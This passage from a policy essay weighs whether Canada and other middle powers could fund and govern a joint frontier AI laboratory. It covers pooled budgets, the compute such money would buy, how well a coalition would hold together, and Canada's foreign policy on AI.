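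Middle powers building a joint frontier laboratory could copy CERN's voting system more easily than its openness. CERN's physicists publish their results, but a frontier laboratory would have to keep dangerous capabilities secret, perhaps even from some of the governments paying for it. Members would also have to agree in advance on who could use the model in an emergency.

The table adds up public programmes that five countries have announced or reportedly planned, converted at the approximate exchange rates used earlier.

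| Country | Programme and date | Local currency | C$ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Public compute, 2024–2026 announcements | $2.8 billion | 2.8 |
| United Kingdom | Sovereign AI, 2025–2026 announcements | £1.6 billion | 3.0 |
| Japan | New domestic developer, five-year plan reported in December 2025 | ¥1 trillion | 9.0 |
| South Korea | Frontier programme, planned from 2027 | 4.7 trillion won | 4.8 |
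| France | National AI strategy, spending since 2018 | €2.5 billion | 4.0 |
| Total | | | 23.6 |

This total overstates the money available for training models, because France has already spent much of its share and several of the programmes pay for other things. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending for 2026 averaging US$181 billion each, or about C$250 billion. The five countries' combined money would cover about five weeks of one such company's spending. Spread over five years, it would be C$4.7 billion a year, less than 2 percent of the company's annual total.

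OpenAI is a fairer comparison because it mainly develops AI. Epoch AI estimated that it spent about US$7 billion (C$9.7 billion) on compute in 2024. The pooled budget would pay for about half of that each year, and less than a third of the annual cost of the CERN for AI plan.

A single large training run is more affordable. At Brookfield's estimate of more than $40 million per megawatt, a 100 MW site would cost at least $4 billion. If each chip needed 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the site could hold 50,000 of them. At the speed assumed earlier for South Korea's B200 chips, four months of training would give:

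50,000 × (9 × 10¹⁴) × (1.1 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about as much as Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. One year of pooled money could therefore buy the hardware to match one of the largest training runs of mid-2025, but it would not cover the rest of a laboratory's work. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to the final training of released models.

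Together, middle powers could probably afford to build a model that trailed the leaders by a year or two, but not one that kept up with them. As with Cohere, the trailing model would be worth having mainly if foreign developers stopped publishing open-weight models.

### Whether a coalition would hold together

Governments that want national champions may not want to share a joint laboratory. When Canada and Germany agreed to form a digital alliance in December 2025, their ministers stressed the importance of "growing commercial champions", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025). France has Mistral, and South Korea is funding three competing teams. Each government would want the joint laboratory's jobs, and might keep more of its good researchers at home than it sent there.

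Airbus, which joined European aircraft makers together, shows that governments can overcome such rivalry, but dividing the work can cause problems. German and French engineers used incompatible versions of the same design software for the A380 airliner, so some of its wiring didn't fit, which contributed to a delay of about two years. An AI coalition could avoid some of these problems by sharing what national champions don't compete over, such as safety tests and spare computing capacity.

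Decisions could also come too late. Anthropic produced three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026, while Burnham's compact is not due until November 2027. IPS Journal replies that governments can move quickly in a crisis, as they did when they created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and FATF in 1989. Both started quickly, but with United States support. An AI board would also have to keep making quick decisions after it opened. Members could agree in advance on rules that let technical staff share test results and incident reports immediately, so that only changes to the rules would need ministers.

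American pressure is a more serious danger because Washington can offer each member a separate deal. Canada dropped its digital services tax under such pressure. IPS Journal also blames Trump's withdrawal for the unravelling of the 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax. An AI coalition could likewise lose a member if the United States promised that country earlier access to new models.

A common market for safe AI would give members more bargaining power. Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Australia together have about 310 million people, not far below the American population. Adding the EU would bring the total to about 760 million. Common rules would also address CIGI's objection that a distinct Canadian law would burden exporters without influencing foreign developers.

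Members could discourage defections by making the benefits of cooperation depend on fulfilling its duties. A country that stopped requiring incident reports, for example, could lose its right to shared computing time and other members' test results. Building capacity would then help to keep the protective rules in force. But the penalty would work only if members valued the shared computing time and test results enough to want to keep them.

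Some people object that a joint laboratory might push other frontier developers to release models sooner, and that it would give thieves one more place to steal a dangerous model from. A laboratory two years behind the leaders would put little pressure on them, but the pressure would grow as the laboratory caught up. Its founding agreement could require outside testing and a vote of members before it trained anything more capable than the best existing models. If the partners shared computers and tests first, they would avoid most of this risk and learn whether they could work together.

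### The missing foreign policy

Djuric (2026) interprets AI for All as a bid for leadership in *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race*. Marijan argues that the strategy treats AI largely as a domestic economic matter and doesn't identify the international forums in which Canada intends to lead. She also warns that if each ally builds its own models and standards, their defence and intelligence systems may stop working together. Canada and Germany, for example, could each become more independent but find it harder to share a warning.

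Her criticism applies less now than it did in June, because Canada has since joined the European supercomputing program, signed the Paris declaration and promoted the stability board. But the government has not explained how it would choose between these projects when they conflict. An FSB-style board needs the United States and China as members to be fully effective, while the Sovereign Technology Alliance exists to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, most of them American.

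Marijan also wants Ottawa to define the "Canadian values" it invokes and explain how it will uphold them under financial or political pressure. Canada's 12 partners include Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have capital for data centres but restrict political speech. Ottawa could accept Gulf investment in a Canadian data centre while refusing to share tools that would help a government monitor its critics. It should publish that limit before negotiating the investment, because refusing a partner will be harder once billions of dollars are on offer.
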